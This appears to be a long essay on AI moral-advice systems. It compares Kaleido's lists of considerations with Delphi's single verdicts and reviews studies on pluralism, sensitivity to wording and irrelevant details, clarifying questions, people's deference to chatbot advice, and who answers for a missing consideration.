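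Sorensen, Moore and colleagues face this problem in their roadmap when they define the range of answers a pluralistic system should present. They count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. Developers may add their own restrictions, for instance for safety. In practice, developers could survey people and require a minimum level of support, or draw up a list of unreasonable answers.

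Requiring a minimum level of support doesn't reliably separate good reasons from bad ones. Prejudice against Roma people would pass wherever it is common, while an early argument against slavery might have failed for lack of supporters. Restrictions set by the developers could correct such results, but only if the developers' moral judgment is better than the public's. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues accept that pluralism may never be completely neutral, and claim only that it can be a fairer way to respond.

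More recent work still needs a standard for which views to include. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* describes the target as viewpoints whose relevance or defensibility someone has "elicited or validated". *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model to present several defensible perspectives directly, within what it calls the "socially acceptable window". An outsider can at least examine and change Kaleido's numerical cut-offs, but a model that learns the limits of acceptable opinion in training has no such setting.

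With hateful speech, it can be hard to tell whether listing a value is fair or creates false balance. Sorensen and colleagues ran Kaleido on Social Bias Frames, which contains both hateful and harmless posts. The values it most often listed against the posts included respect, equality and tolerance, and those it most often listed in their favour included freedom of speech and humour. Some people would think it fair to list freedom of speech in favour of posting a racist joke, but others would call that false balance, because the right to post the joke doesn't make posting it any better.

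I would rather the system refused — but the case for refusing depends on how controversial the judgment is.

Refusing is clearly better in the genocide case, since almost everyone would agree that an excuse about jobs is contrived. But people have a real moral disagreement about the racist joke, so whoever sets the filter takes a side. If developers publish their standard, readers can at least see which side they took.

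Sorensen, Moore and colleagues suggest showing how much support or certainty each answer has. An unusual reason could then stay on the list without looking common. They add that language models of the time did this poorly. Even with accurate figures, a reason's popularity would not show whether it is a good reason.

### Systems that have to act

A model can leave the weighing to a person who reads its list of considerations, but a system that has to act, like the chess tutor in *MoReBench*, must do the weighing itself.

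The operator can choose the priorities in advance. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) does this for military medical triage. One of its prompts tells the model to put the continuing care of existing patients first. Another tells it to favour risky options and to finish with one numbered answer. These instructions are openly normative, and a critic can see which value the operator chose.

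If nobody chooses the priorities, they come from the model's training. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* put 50 medical dilemmas to 12 models, ten times each, and to 25 doctors in the United States. The doctors often disagreed, and in 24 of the cases neither option won more than 70 percent of their votes. A typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82 percent of the cases, and its answers didn't vary more where the doctors were more divided. Even without an instruction to choose, about 99 percent of the models' responses recommended one of the options.

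The same models usually mentioned values on both sides before recommending anything, but their decisions were still one-sided. A single doctor should treat similar patients alike, and a patient who disagrees with that doctor's priorities can ask another. But if a hospital relies on one model, every patient gets advice based on the same priorities.

The researchers also estimated those priorities from the choices, using a weighted sum much like Kaleido's. Respect for the patient's wishes received 43.7 percent of the weight in the doctors' combined decisions, but only 6.1 to 12.8 percent in those of four models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4. The estimates are rough, since the top priority stayed the same for only six of the 12 models when other doctors reassessed which values each option served. If the gap is real, such a model could describe a patient's wishes fairly and then recommend overriding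 them more often than most doctors would.

Sorensen and colleagues hope that modelling values will help automated decision-makers act on those values, but they also say that nobody should use their dataset for real-world decisions or advice. A system could instead give the list of considerations to a person and wait for them to decide. That works when the question is whether to tell a kind lie, but in a psychiatric emergency the patient may leave before anyone has decided whether to hold her.

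## Are lists of considerations less easily swayed by wording and missing context?

Delphi rated genocide as acceptable once a user added "if it makes everyone happy". Delphi gives only one judgment, so the added words could change the whole answer or have no visible effect. A model that lists considerations could count happiness in favour of the act and the right to life against it. The phrase would then add one item to the list, and the reader would still see the main objection.

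This works only if the phrase has no other effect on the list. It could also change the valence of an existing line, or lower a consideration's relevance score until Kaleido drops it. Kaleido is the same kind of language model as Delphi, so the list format doesn't prevent either effect. Even then, happiness is a contrived reason for genocide, so listing it replaces a wording error with false balance.

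### Leticia and Marco

Sorensen and colleagues show how Kaleido responds to added words with three descriptions of a kiss:

| Description | Consent | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Leticia kisses Marco | Relevant, could support or oppose | Not usually relevant |
| Leticia kisses Marco when he doesn't agree | Relevant, opposes | Not usually relevant |
| Leticia kisses Marco when he is sick | Relevant, could support or oppose | Relevant, opposes |

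These changes are sensible because Marco's refusal settles whether consent counts for or against the action, and his illness makes health relevant without affecting the line about consent. The researchers call the example qualitative, but say that they didn't cherry-pick it and that Kaleido behaved similarly on other variations.

However, each added phrase changes the moral situation, so the list should change too. The wording objection is about changes in phrasing that shouldn't affect the list. A test of that would compare the lists for "Leticia kisses Marco when he doesn't agree" and "Leticia kisses Marco against his will" to see whether they match.

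### A test with paraphrases

A proper test would use many pairs of descriptions that people agree mean the same thing, such as "telling a friend I like her painting when I don't" and "pretending to like a friend's painting". The system would write a list for each, and researchers would compare the lists on three measures. The results here are invented:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Result for the painting |
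|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Matching items divided by all distinct items on the two lists | 6 / 10 = 60% |
| Change of valence | Matching items whose valence differs, divided by all matching items | 1 / 6 = 17% |
| Change of relevance | Average difference in relevance score for the same considerations | 0.04 |

In this example, each list has eight items, and six of them match. The relevance measure should also include considerations that are on neither list, because a small change in score matters most near the cut-off.

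Matching items across two lists is difficult because the same consideration can be worded differently. Kaleido removes near-duplicates, so one list might keep "be environmentally responsible" and the other "contribute to a cleaner environment". Counting these as different would exaggerate how much wording sways the lists. Zhu and Lazar had the same problem when comparing rubrics written by experts and models. They removed the opening verb from each criterion, so that "enumerates the stakeholders" and "mentions the stakeholders" would look alike. A program then found pairs with similar meanings, and a language model read both rubrics in full to decide whether each pair matched. The same method could work for lists of considerations.

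The test would also need pairs with a real moral difference, like the descriptions of Leticia and Marco. Otherwise a system that printed "honesty, safety, respect" for every act would get a perfect score. General models often give different answers to the same question, so researchers would have to measure that variation and subtract it.

To find out whether lists are less easily swayed than verdicts, researchers would have to run a single-verdict model on the same pairs. The comparison isn't straightforward, because a list has more parts that can change. Suppose each of eight lines has a 95 percent chance of staying the same after a paraphrase, independently of the others. The chance that all eight stay the same is 0.95⁸, or about 66 percent. This list would change more often than a verdict with a 95 percent chance of staying the same, but most changes would affect only one line. Frequent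 small changes are probably better than rare complete reversals for a reader who weighs the reasons herself.

### Irrelevant details in the prompt

Several studies of general models have measured how details that shouldn't matter affect moral answers, though most tested verdicts. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short stories or pictures before moral questions. Half of their 60 "distractors" were texts and half were images, with equal numbers of positive, neutral and negative ones. In one negative story, a drunk man who smells of urine grabs your sleeve outside a train station. In a positive one, you enjoy breakfast with a newspaper on a Saturday morning.

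After the story, the model had to choose between two actions from the MoralChoice dataset, one of which followed a moral rule, such as "do not deceive", while the other broke it. The table gives the average probability, in percent, that each model assigned to the rule-following action in scenarios with a clearly better choice:

| Model | No story | Neutral story | Negative story |
|---|---|---|---|
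| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 96.2 | 75.7 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 98.0 | 98.8 | 86.1 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 97.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 98.8 |

The paper's headline result, a shift of more than 30 percent, comes from the small Llama model. Neutral stories produced more than two thirds of the same drop in Llama, so much of it may have come from the extra length rather than the emotional content. GPT-4.1, by far the most capable of the four models, lost only about one point. The study shows that irrelevant details can badly distort a small model's verdicts, but it gives little reason to expect large effects in the best current models.

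Reasoning before answering also helped. On 50 scenarios, negative stories lowered Qwen3's score by 7.4 points when it answered immediately, but by only 1.2 points when it reasoned first. This is mildly encouraging for lists, since reasoning usually includes writing out some considerations. But some of the reasoning still connected the story to the question. In one case, Qwen3 wrote that an earlier experience with a messy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood and influenced the decision.

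One part of the study comes closer to testing lists. Shaw and colleagues gave the models 250 dilemmas from a Reddit forum and asked for a verdict and a paragraph of reasoning. Another program scored how strongly each paragraph drew on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. These scores typically moved by less than 2 percent when the team added a story, but some verdicts changed a great deal. Qwen3's average probability of blaming the person who wrote the post fell from 48.5 percent to 12.4 percent when the added story was negative.

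This could mean that the considerations stay stable while the weighing changes, which would favour a system that leaves the weighing to the reader. But the five categories are too broad to establish that. A model that opposes a kind lie because it would damage trust and one that supports it because the truth would hurt could both score highly on care. The scores therefore wouldn't show whether care had switched from counting against the lie to counting for it. Such a switch is one of the main things a paraphrase test has to detect.

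Zhu and Lazar also cite Cheung and colleagues (2025), who report that language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decisions. This finding, too, is about decisions rather than lists of considerations.

### Finding the relevant facts

Kilov and colleagues tested lists directly by asking six models from 2024 and early 2025 to identify the morally relevant features of a situation, give each a weight so that the weights added up to 100, and explain why each mattered. The models also had to reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Members of the public answered the same questions, and nearly 600 other people compared the answers in pairs.

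The first experiment used 12 published scenarios. Four of the six models did better than the public at identifying relevant features, and none did worse. The second experiment used 12 newly written scenarios that mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones and avoided morally loaded language. None of the models did better than the public on these, and three did worse.

The differences were fairly small. The researchers estimated a strength β for each model, with the public's strength set at 0. The chance that a judge prefers the model's answer is then:

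P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest strength in the second experiment, −0.35, which means it would win about 41 percent of comparisons with the public. GPT-4o had the highest strength in the first experiment, 0.33, which means it would win about 58 percent.

The public's answers were also better than an average person's, because the researchers chose the best of several for each scenario. Professional philosophers, who took part only in the second experiment, did no better than this selected public. The two experiments also used different situations, so irrelevant details may not account for the whole change. To isolate the effect of those details, researchers would have to give the models the same situation with and without them.

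Still, the results suggest that irrelevant details can affect lists of considerations. Kaleido's short inputs largely hide this problem, because someone who types "telling a friend I like her painting when I don't" has already left out the details that don't matter. A longer description would supply more context, but also more irrelevant details.

### The question can change the reasons

The way a user asks for moral advice can also affect which considerations a model mentions. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tested six models on whether a witness should report a crime, varying the seriousness of the crime and the witness's closeness to the offender. For each case, the study asked "Is it right to report it?", "Do people report it?" and "Do you report it?", then counted the words in each answer that expressed particular moral values.

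In one case, a witness sees their best friend burgling a house. When asked what was right, OpenAI's o3-mini recommended reporting the friend, and 60 percent of its moral words concerned fairness, while none concerned loyalty. When asked what people do, it predicted that they wouldn't report the friend, and 67 percent of its moral words concerned loyalty. The other models showed a similar shift.

These questions differ in meaning, since what people do may differ from what they should do, so the shift is reasonable. But a request for just "the considerations" is ambiguous. A model could interpret it as asking for good reasons or for the reasons that usually move people, and loyalty might appear on only one list. Developers who want stable lists should specify which kind of reasons they mean.

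### Consistency without better judgment

A system that passed the paraphrase test could still produce wrong lists. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, found a similar problem with verdicts when they trained a small Gemma 4 model to argue better about moral dilemmas. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to check that nobody could fulfil both duties in any of them. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from an assigned moral theory, then judged them against each other in pairs. Training rewarded it for the arguments that won.

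The trained model's verdicts became more consistent. On ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios, swapping the order of the two options changed its verdict in 6.6 percent of cases, down from 14.3 percent before training. But its judgment didn't improve on other tests:

| Test | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the framing of a user's request for advice | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Sides with the user whichever party tells the story | 45.3 | 44.0 |
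| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5 | 53.4 |

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used the model itself to classify whether its advice accepted the user's framing, but they also found an increase in acceptance when they used a larger model that they hadn't trained. They suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts may adopt whatever premise the user supplies. They trained only one size of model, so the effect may not occur at other sizes.

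The study doesn't test lists, but a list could fail in the same way. For example, Kaleido could treat every paraphrase of "driving at the maximum speed of the road" as breaking the law, and its lists would then be consistent but wrong. A paraphrase test therefore needs to be paired with a check of whether the considerations are right.

The study also suggests that a model with steady verdicts may not produce steady lists. After training, the same model became *less* consistent at comparing arguments written by people. The order of the arguments changed its preference in 38.5 percent of pairs, up from 29.9 percent.

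### Asking for the missing fact

Like Delphi, Kaleido works from one short description, so its output can't account for facts the user leaves out. Its lists can at least help a reader notice that something is missing. For "Leticia kisses Marco", Kaleido gives consent the valence "either", which suggests checking whether Marco agreed, while a bare "it's okay" would not. But the list doesn't include that question, and "either" can also mean that people disagree about the consideration, so the reader has to work out whether a fact is missing and which one.

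Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *ClarifyDelphi*, took a different approach and built a system that asks for more information. If someone describes offering a cup of coffee, "Who did you offer it to?" is a useful question, because the answer could be a colleague or a toddler. "When did you offer it?" probably isn't. ClarifyDelphi learns to prefer the first kind of question in four steps:

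1. It writes a question about the situation, after initial training on questions from crowdworkers.
2. Another model imagines two answers, one that strengthens the usual judgment of the act and one that weakens it.
3. A further model combines each answer with the original description, as in "offering a cup of coffee to a toddler".
4. Delphi judges both descriptions, and ClarifyDelphi gets a larger reward the more the two judgments differ.

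To measure the difference, the researchers compare the probabilities that Delphi gives to "good", "okay" and "bad" in the two cases:

Reward = H(M) − ½ [H(P₁) + H(P₂)]

Here P₁ and P₂ are the two sets of probabilities, M is their average, and H is entropy, which measures how evenly probabilities are spread. If the answer doesn't affect Delphi's judgment, P₁ and P₂ are the same and the reward is 0. If Delphi rates the coffee 90 percent likely to be okay after one answer and 90 percent likely to be bad after the other, the reward is about 0.53 bits. If the probability of "okay" is 50 percent after one answer and 60 percent after the other, the reward is less than 0.01 bits.

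Crowdworkers judged questions about 500 situations by trying to think of one answer that would support their own judgment of the act and another that would reverse it. ClarifyDelphi's questions scored 0.44 out of 1 on whether the workers could think of both, compared with 0.37 for a system that always asked "why". This is a modest improvement, and asking "why" already works fairly well.

The method also relies on Delphi's judgments to determine which facts matter. Delphi's judgment about practising drums changed when the time moved from 12:15pm to 12:30pm, so ClarifyDelphi could earn a reward for asking the exact time. Pyatkin and colleagues found some evidence that the facts that change Delphi's judgments are not always the ones people think matter. Another version of their system wrote many questions and picked the one whose hypothetical answers led to the most different judgments from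 Delphi. Answers to these questions reversed Delphi's judgment 33 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for ClarifyDelphi, but the questions scored only 0.35 in human evaluation.

There may also be no single missing fact. When five workers wrote questions about "tipping people decently", some asked about the service and one asked whether the person could afford to tip. The researchers limit ClarifyDelphi to three questions in a row because later questions become repetitive and less relevant.

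A system could combine the two approaches by asking whether Marco agreed, adding the answer to the description and then writing a list. This would reduce the missing-context problem more than a list alone, if the system asked about the right things.

General models can name missing information and ask for it in a conversation, but being able to name it doesn't mean they will ask. In the first experiment by Kilov and colleagues, four of the six models did better than the public when asked what else they would need to know. On the Reddit dilemmas, Shaw and colleagues let four models answer that they needed more information, and none gave that answer an average probability above 0.05 percent. The posts were fairly long, so more information may rarely have been necessary, but probabilities this low suggest that those models tend to give a verdict instead.

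### Efficiency beside duty

Lists do more to separate the different kinds of judgment that Delphi's verdicts mix together. Delphi answered "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with an allergy, the same phrase it might use for a lie. A list could give health as the reason not to drink the milk, and most readers would recognise this as medical advice. It could also give separate reasons for Delphi's warnings about coffee, one for Mormons and another for pregnant women.

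Kaleido's published lists mix moral reasons with other kinds. The list for driving at the maximum speed of the road contains both efficiency and a duty to follow traffic laws. The one for gambling with one's boss contains financial well-being, personal enjoyment, professionalism and a duty to uphold company policies. Someone who wants only moral reasons can skip the line about enjoyment.

But Kaleido sorts the reasons into values, rights and duties, not into moral, legal, practical and social ones, so each heading can contain several of these kinds. A duty to follow traffic laws is partly legal, while a duty to uphold company policies comes from a job. Calling both "duties" may make a workplace rule look like a moral obligation.

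Adding a label such as "legal" or "practical" to each line would help in easy cases, but in others the right label depends on context. Financial well-being is mostly a practical concern for a single person who gambles with spare money, but a moral one for a parent who gambles with money meant to feed their children. If a system is given only the fact that someone is gambling with their boss, it doesn't have enough information to choose the right label.

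## Can people contest a list of considerations, and who answers for it?

Someone who disagrees with Delphi's "it's wrong" can only reject the whole verdict. A list gives her separate claims to dispute. If she asks about telling a kind lie about a friend's paintings and reads that trust counts against it, she can reply that the friend expects kind words and wouldn't feel betrayed.

### What a user can change

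The version of Kaleido that turns a list into a verdict lets users give any consideration a weight of zero. A user who thinks that trust merely repeats honesty can remove it, which was enough to change the verdict on the lie to "acceptable" in the invented example. She can then show other people which consideration she rejected, and they can argue with her about whether she should have.

But a weight of zero doesn't show why she rejected the line. A card player might remove honesty because it doesn't apply to bluffing, while someone else might remove it because being honest would be inconvenient. Kaleido treats both edits the same way, so the edited list doesn't show whether the removal was justified.

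Users have less control over what they add. Someone can ask Kaleido about loyalty, but Kaleido rates how relevant it is and labels it as supporting or opposing the lie. If the label is "opposing" and she thinks loyalty supports the lie, setting its weight to zero removes loyalty from the list but doesn't reverse the label. A programmer could reverse it, because the code is public, but most users couldn't.

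Each edit also changes only one person's list. If a user removes trust from the list for a lie, the next person who asks about the same lie will still see trust listed. Talat and colleagues want people to contest moral claims in public debate, and a private edit contributes nothing to that. Developers could collect the edits and remove lines that many users reject, but then a majority would decide which reasons everyone sees, and the averaging objection would apply again.

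The person with the most reason to object to the list may never see it. For example, if someone consults the list before telling a friend that her painting is lovely, the friend can't remove anything from it.

### What a user can't reach

Sorensen and colleagues describe Kaleido's explanations as post-hoc, so refuting one doesn't change the label beside it. If a user reads that driving at the maximum speed of the road breaches a duty to follow traffic laws, she can reply that she drives at the legal limit, but the label stays "opposes". To change the label, she has to reword the description and run Kaleido again.

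She also can't dispute a consideration she doesn't see. The standard version of Kaleido generates 100 candidates and prints about eight. Most of the other 92 are probably near-repeats, since the version without a relevance filter still printed only about eleven items. So the filter seems to remove about three distinct considerations from a typical list. Anyone who runs the code can loosen the cut-offs to see them, but someone who reads only the finished list can't. Loosening the cut-offs doesn't reveal considerations that Kaleido never generated.

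Users can argue with a general language model, and this can change its answer. But when an experiment in *MoReBench* replaced models' reasoning with an expert's argument for the opposite choice, the models usually switched to that choice, whichever side the argument supported. Changing a model's answer therefore doesn't show that the user was right.

### Do people weigh the reasons they get?

A right to dispute reasons does little good if people don't examine them. Several experiments on how chatbots' moral advice affects people give some grounds for concern.

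Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) ran an early study, *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked it in various wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it. They then showed each participant one of six answers and a dilemma about a runaway trolley, and asked for a judgment. In one version, a bystander can switch the trolley to a track where it will kill one person instead of five. In the other, he can push a large stranger off a bridge to stop the trolley.

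People's judgments moved towards whichever advice they had read. In the bridge dilemma, the advice reversed the majority view. It had almost the same effect whether the researchers attributed it to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor". Yet 80 percent of participants said they would have judged the same way without it.

Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could afterwards correctly identify their adviser and the advice. They had planned this exclusion in advance, but it probably makes the effect look larger than it would be among careless readers. The advice also came from a chatbot that is now almost four years old. Ikeda (2024) got broadly similar results with 1,925 people in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, although some decisions were harder to influence, especially those based on negative emotions.

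As a remedy, Krügel and colleagues suggested that chatbots decline to take a moral stance and ideally give arguments on both sides, along with a caveat. Kaleido does something close to this. Krügel and colleagues doubted that the remedy would be enough, because a chatbot may not recognise an everyday dilemma as a moral one.

*Justification optional* (2026), a later experiment by the same researchers, adds another reason for doubt. They gave 1,269 people advice with or without an argument, and people accepted it about equally readily either way.

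Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) studied more ordinary choices in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns that a stranger would pay $300. UK participants marked what the seller should do on a 100-point scale from selfish to altruistic.

In one of their studies, 490 people answered a dilemma, tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI, and then answered again after reading its advice on the dilemma. The researchers had made AdviceAI give half of them absurd advice during the trial. Asked about lazy teammates, it recommended daily interpretive dance and three kinds of potted plant. These people rated it far lower, but its later advice on the dilemma influenced them just as much. Selfish and altruistic advice moved people's answers about 24 points apart after a sensible trial and about 29 points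 apart after an absurd one, which isn't a significant difference.

A further study, with 663 people, varied the reasons. AdviceAI always recommended the selfish option:

| Support for the recommendation | Example for the laptop | Average change in people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Good reasons | The extra $100 could pay for education | About 10 points more selfish |
| No reasons | The dilemma again in other words | 7 points more selfish |
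| Absurd reasons | Laptops become sentient and may feel underappreciated | 7 points more altruistic |

Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation as long as nothing about it looks badly wrong. People who got good reasons were more likely to say the reasons made them rethink, but their views didn't shift significantly more than those of people who got no reasons.

The evidence for deference is weaker than it looks. The 10-point figure follows from the published averages, and a study of this size can't rule out that good reasons add several points. The laptop dilemma was also easy to understand. Anyone can see that $300 is more than $200, so a recommendation without reasons may have led people to think of the obvious reason themselves. Reasons might have more effect when they mention something the reader has overlooked.

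The absurd reasons backfired, which is mildly encouraging because it means people read the advice and rejected it when it made no sense. Landes and colleagues hadn't predicted this result and advise caution about it. Kaleido's mistakes, such as its misreading of "maximum speed", are also much harder to spot than an absurdity like a sentient laptop.

The advice in these experiments always recommended one side, so none of them tests a list of reasons on both sides. Such a list gives readers no recommendation to defer to, though they might still side with the longer column. A useful test could show one group Kaleido's list for driving, with its three mistaken lines, show another group a corrected list, and compare their judgments. It would also ask people to mark any line they rejected. If the two groups judged alike, the marks would show whether readers had noticed the mistakes or the mistaken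 lines hadn't influenced them.

For someone who has already made up her mind, the most useful part of a list is the reasons against her view. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), about 32 percent of participants reversed their judgment about switching the trolley after reading a model's counterargument, and 37 percent reversed their judgment in the bridge case. But a chatbot that always argues against the user still gives one-sided advice, so the reversals could also reflect deference to the model.

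### Well-liked advice

People also rate AI moral advice highly. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice column in The New York Times. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. The raters found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, but not significantly more nuanced.

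The paper measures *perceived* expertise. A column has to interest thousands of readers as well as help one, and raters may prefer advice because it is clear and polite. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such studies should be treated with caution. Researchers have also disagreed about an earlier study. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) found that 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those written by university students. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to style.

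High ratings don't show that people check the advice. Readers may also fail to check Kaleido's lists, which people rated slightly above GPT-4's, since they have less reason to look for a missing consideration in a list they already like.

### Applying a person's values or questioning them

Philosophers debated artificial moral advisers before Delphi existed. In 2018, Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an adviser that would apply the user's values more consistently and with more information than she could herself. For example, a vegetarian who cares most about animal suffering could learn which foods cause the least. In 2020, Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers instead proposed a Socratic assistant that would question the user and leave her to reach her own conclusion.

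Kaleido with adjustable weights is a crude version of the 2018 proposal. The user decides how much each value counts, and the system works out what follows. This protects her from someone else's priorities but not from her own mistakes. If she gives honesty no weight because she has never thought about what her lies do to other people, the system will still apply that weight.

A Socratic assistant might ask whether she would want her friend to lie to her in the same way. Kaleido's list includes honesty, which could lead her to that question, but it doesn't include the question itself. A general model can provide both the list and the questions, but it has to withhold its recommendation, which such models rarely do unless the user or developer tells them to.

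Both proposals try to avoid moral deference, or believing that an act is right or wrong just because someone else says so. Deference is normal in science, where most people believe physicists about states of matter without checking. But Landes and colleagues point out that it seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong solely because a friend or a priest says it is. Philosophers have argued that such a belief isn't really one's own and that people who defer don't learn to judge for themselves. *Limitations of Computational Morality* cites philosopher Sven Nyholm's related argument that using AI makes it easier to act as if one were more intelligent than to become more intelligent. Someone who reads out Kaleido's list may sound thoughtful about a lie without understanding why honesty matters.

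Other philosophers care more about results. If an adviser judged better than its users, following it would spare other people some harm, and a patient may reasonably care more about getting the right treatment than about her doctor's moral growth. This argument is strongest when a wrong decision hurts someone other than the person making it. But it depends on evidence that the adviser judges better, and neither high reader ratings nor a good score for listing considerations shows that. When the question is whether to tell a kind lie, little is at stake and people reasonably differ, so there is more to lose from giving up one's own judgment.

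### Does a list only assist?

Talat and colleagues would prefer machine learning mainly to assist human decisions. A list of considerations seems to fit that preference because it leaves the decision to a person.

It fits only partly, because the assistance they describe is non-moral. They distinguish machines that follow moral guidelines set by people from machines that do the moral reasoning themselves. A seat belt is the first kind. Kaleido labels honesty as relevant to the lie and as a reason against it, which is already part of the moral reasoning. A tool that looked up the date of the friend's exhibition would help with the decision without doing any moral reasoning.

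Whether a person really makes the decision also depends on how she uses the list. Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel (2023) wrote in the slides for a seminar talk that "the human in the loop is a placebo rather than a panacea". If people follow advice without weighing it, human control is mostly nominal. A list without a recommendation reduces this risk, but a busy person could still count six lines against and one for, and treat the count as a verdict.

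I think Talat and colleagues could accept a list as a prompt for discussion, for instance in a hospital ethics meeting where people add and remove considerations together. They would have much less reason to accept a list that each user reads alone.

### Who answers for a missing line?

In a hypothetical care home, staff use a system built on Kaleido. A resident with dementia asks a new nurse where her husband is. He died last week, and the nurse wonders whether to say that he is out. The system lists compassion and peace of mind in favour of the lie and honesty against it, but omits the resident's interest in saying goodbye. The nurse tells the lie, the resident misses the funeral, and her family complains.

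The nurse has to answer for the lie. If the system had printed "it's okay", she could have said that she followed its advice, but a list recommends nothing. To that extent, the change of format makes responsibility clearer. However, we usually hold people responsible only for what they could reasonably have known or thought of. A new nurse may not have known about the funeral, and the care home gave her the list precisely to remind her of things she might miss. Someone should therefore answer for the gap in the list as well, and several parties contributed to it:

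| Party | Contribution | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Built GPT-4, which wrote Kaleido's training data | It didn't design Kaleido |
| Crowdworkers | Checked a tenth of that data | They didn't check this list |
| Kaleido's developers | Wrote the instructions and set the cut-offs | They released it for research only |
| The care home | Gave the system to its staff | It left the decision to the nurse |

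Each defence has some merit, and together they could leave the family with nobody to blame but the nurse. If the system had given a verdict instead, the same parties would have contributed to it, and all but the care home could offer the same defence as before. The format changes who makes the final decision, but it doesn't determine who answers for the system's errors.

A list may even help a company avoid responsibility, because the company can claim that it only supplied information. A list could also weaken a legal protection that Talat and colleagues mention, the European right to challenge automated decisions. That right concerns decisions made solely by automated means, so an organisation that gives the list to an employee who makes the final decision could argue that the right doesn't apply.

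Kaleido's considerations are also harder to trace to people than Delphi's verdicts. People made the judgments that Delphi recombined, but GPT-4 wrote Kaleido's considerations, so there may be many that no person ever weighed for the act in question.

Sorensen and colleagues publish a datasheet for their data and a model card for their model, and they argue that open access allows the scientific review needed for accountability. An investigator could rerun the nurse's question and find out whether Kaleido had generated "right to mourn" and filtered it out, or never generated it, which she couldn't do with GPT-4. Knowing where an error arose makes it easier to fix the error and assign blame, but it doesn't commit anyone to accepting that blame or compensating the family. The research-only condition helps here, since a care home that ignored it would have a weak excuse.

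If users can edit the weights, a saved record of them would show who made which choice. If the nurse had set honesty to zero, that would be her decision, and if the care home had fixed the weights for all its staff, it would have to defend them. But if everyone left the defaults alone, the weights would come from relevance scores that nobody chose on moral grounds. Weights therefore add accountability only if a particular person has to set them and put their name to them.

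*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes an older system, MedEthEx, which learned from a medical ethicist who rated how strongly each of four duties applied to a case and then said which response was right. Its advice approximates what that one ethicist would say, so a doctor who disagrees knows whose judgment to question. But it can't learn from two ethicists who disagree. Kaleido includes far more points of view, and partly for that reason it is hard to find anyone who would defend a whole list. A hospital could ask its ethics committee to approve lists for common decisions and publish the members' names. The committee would then answer for any gaps in the lists it had approved, but not in others.
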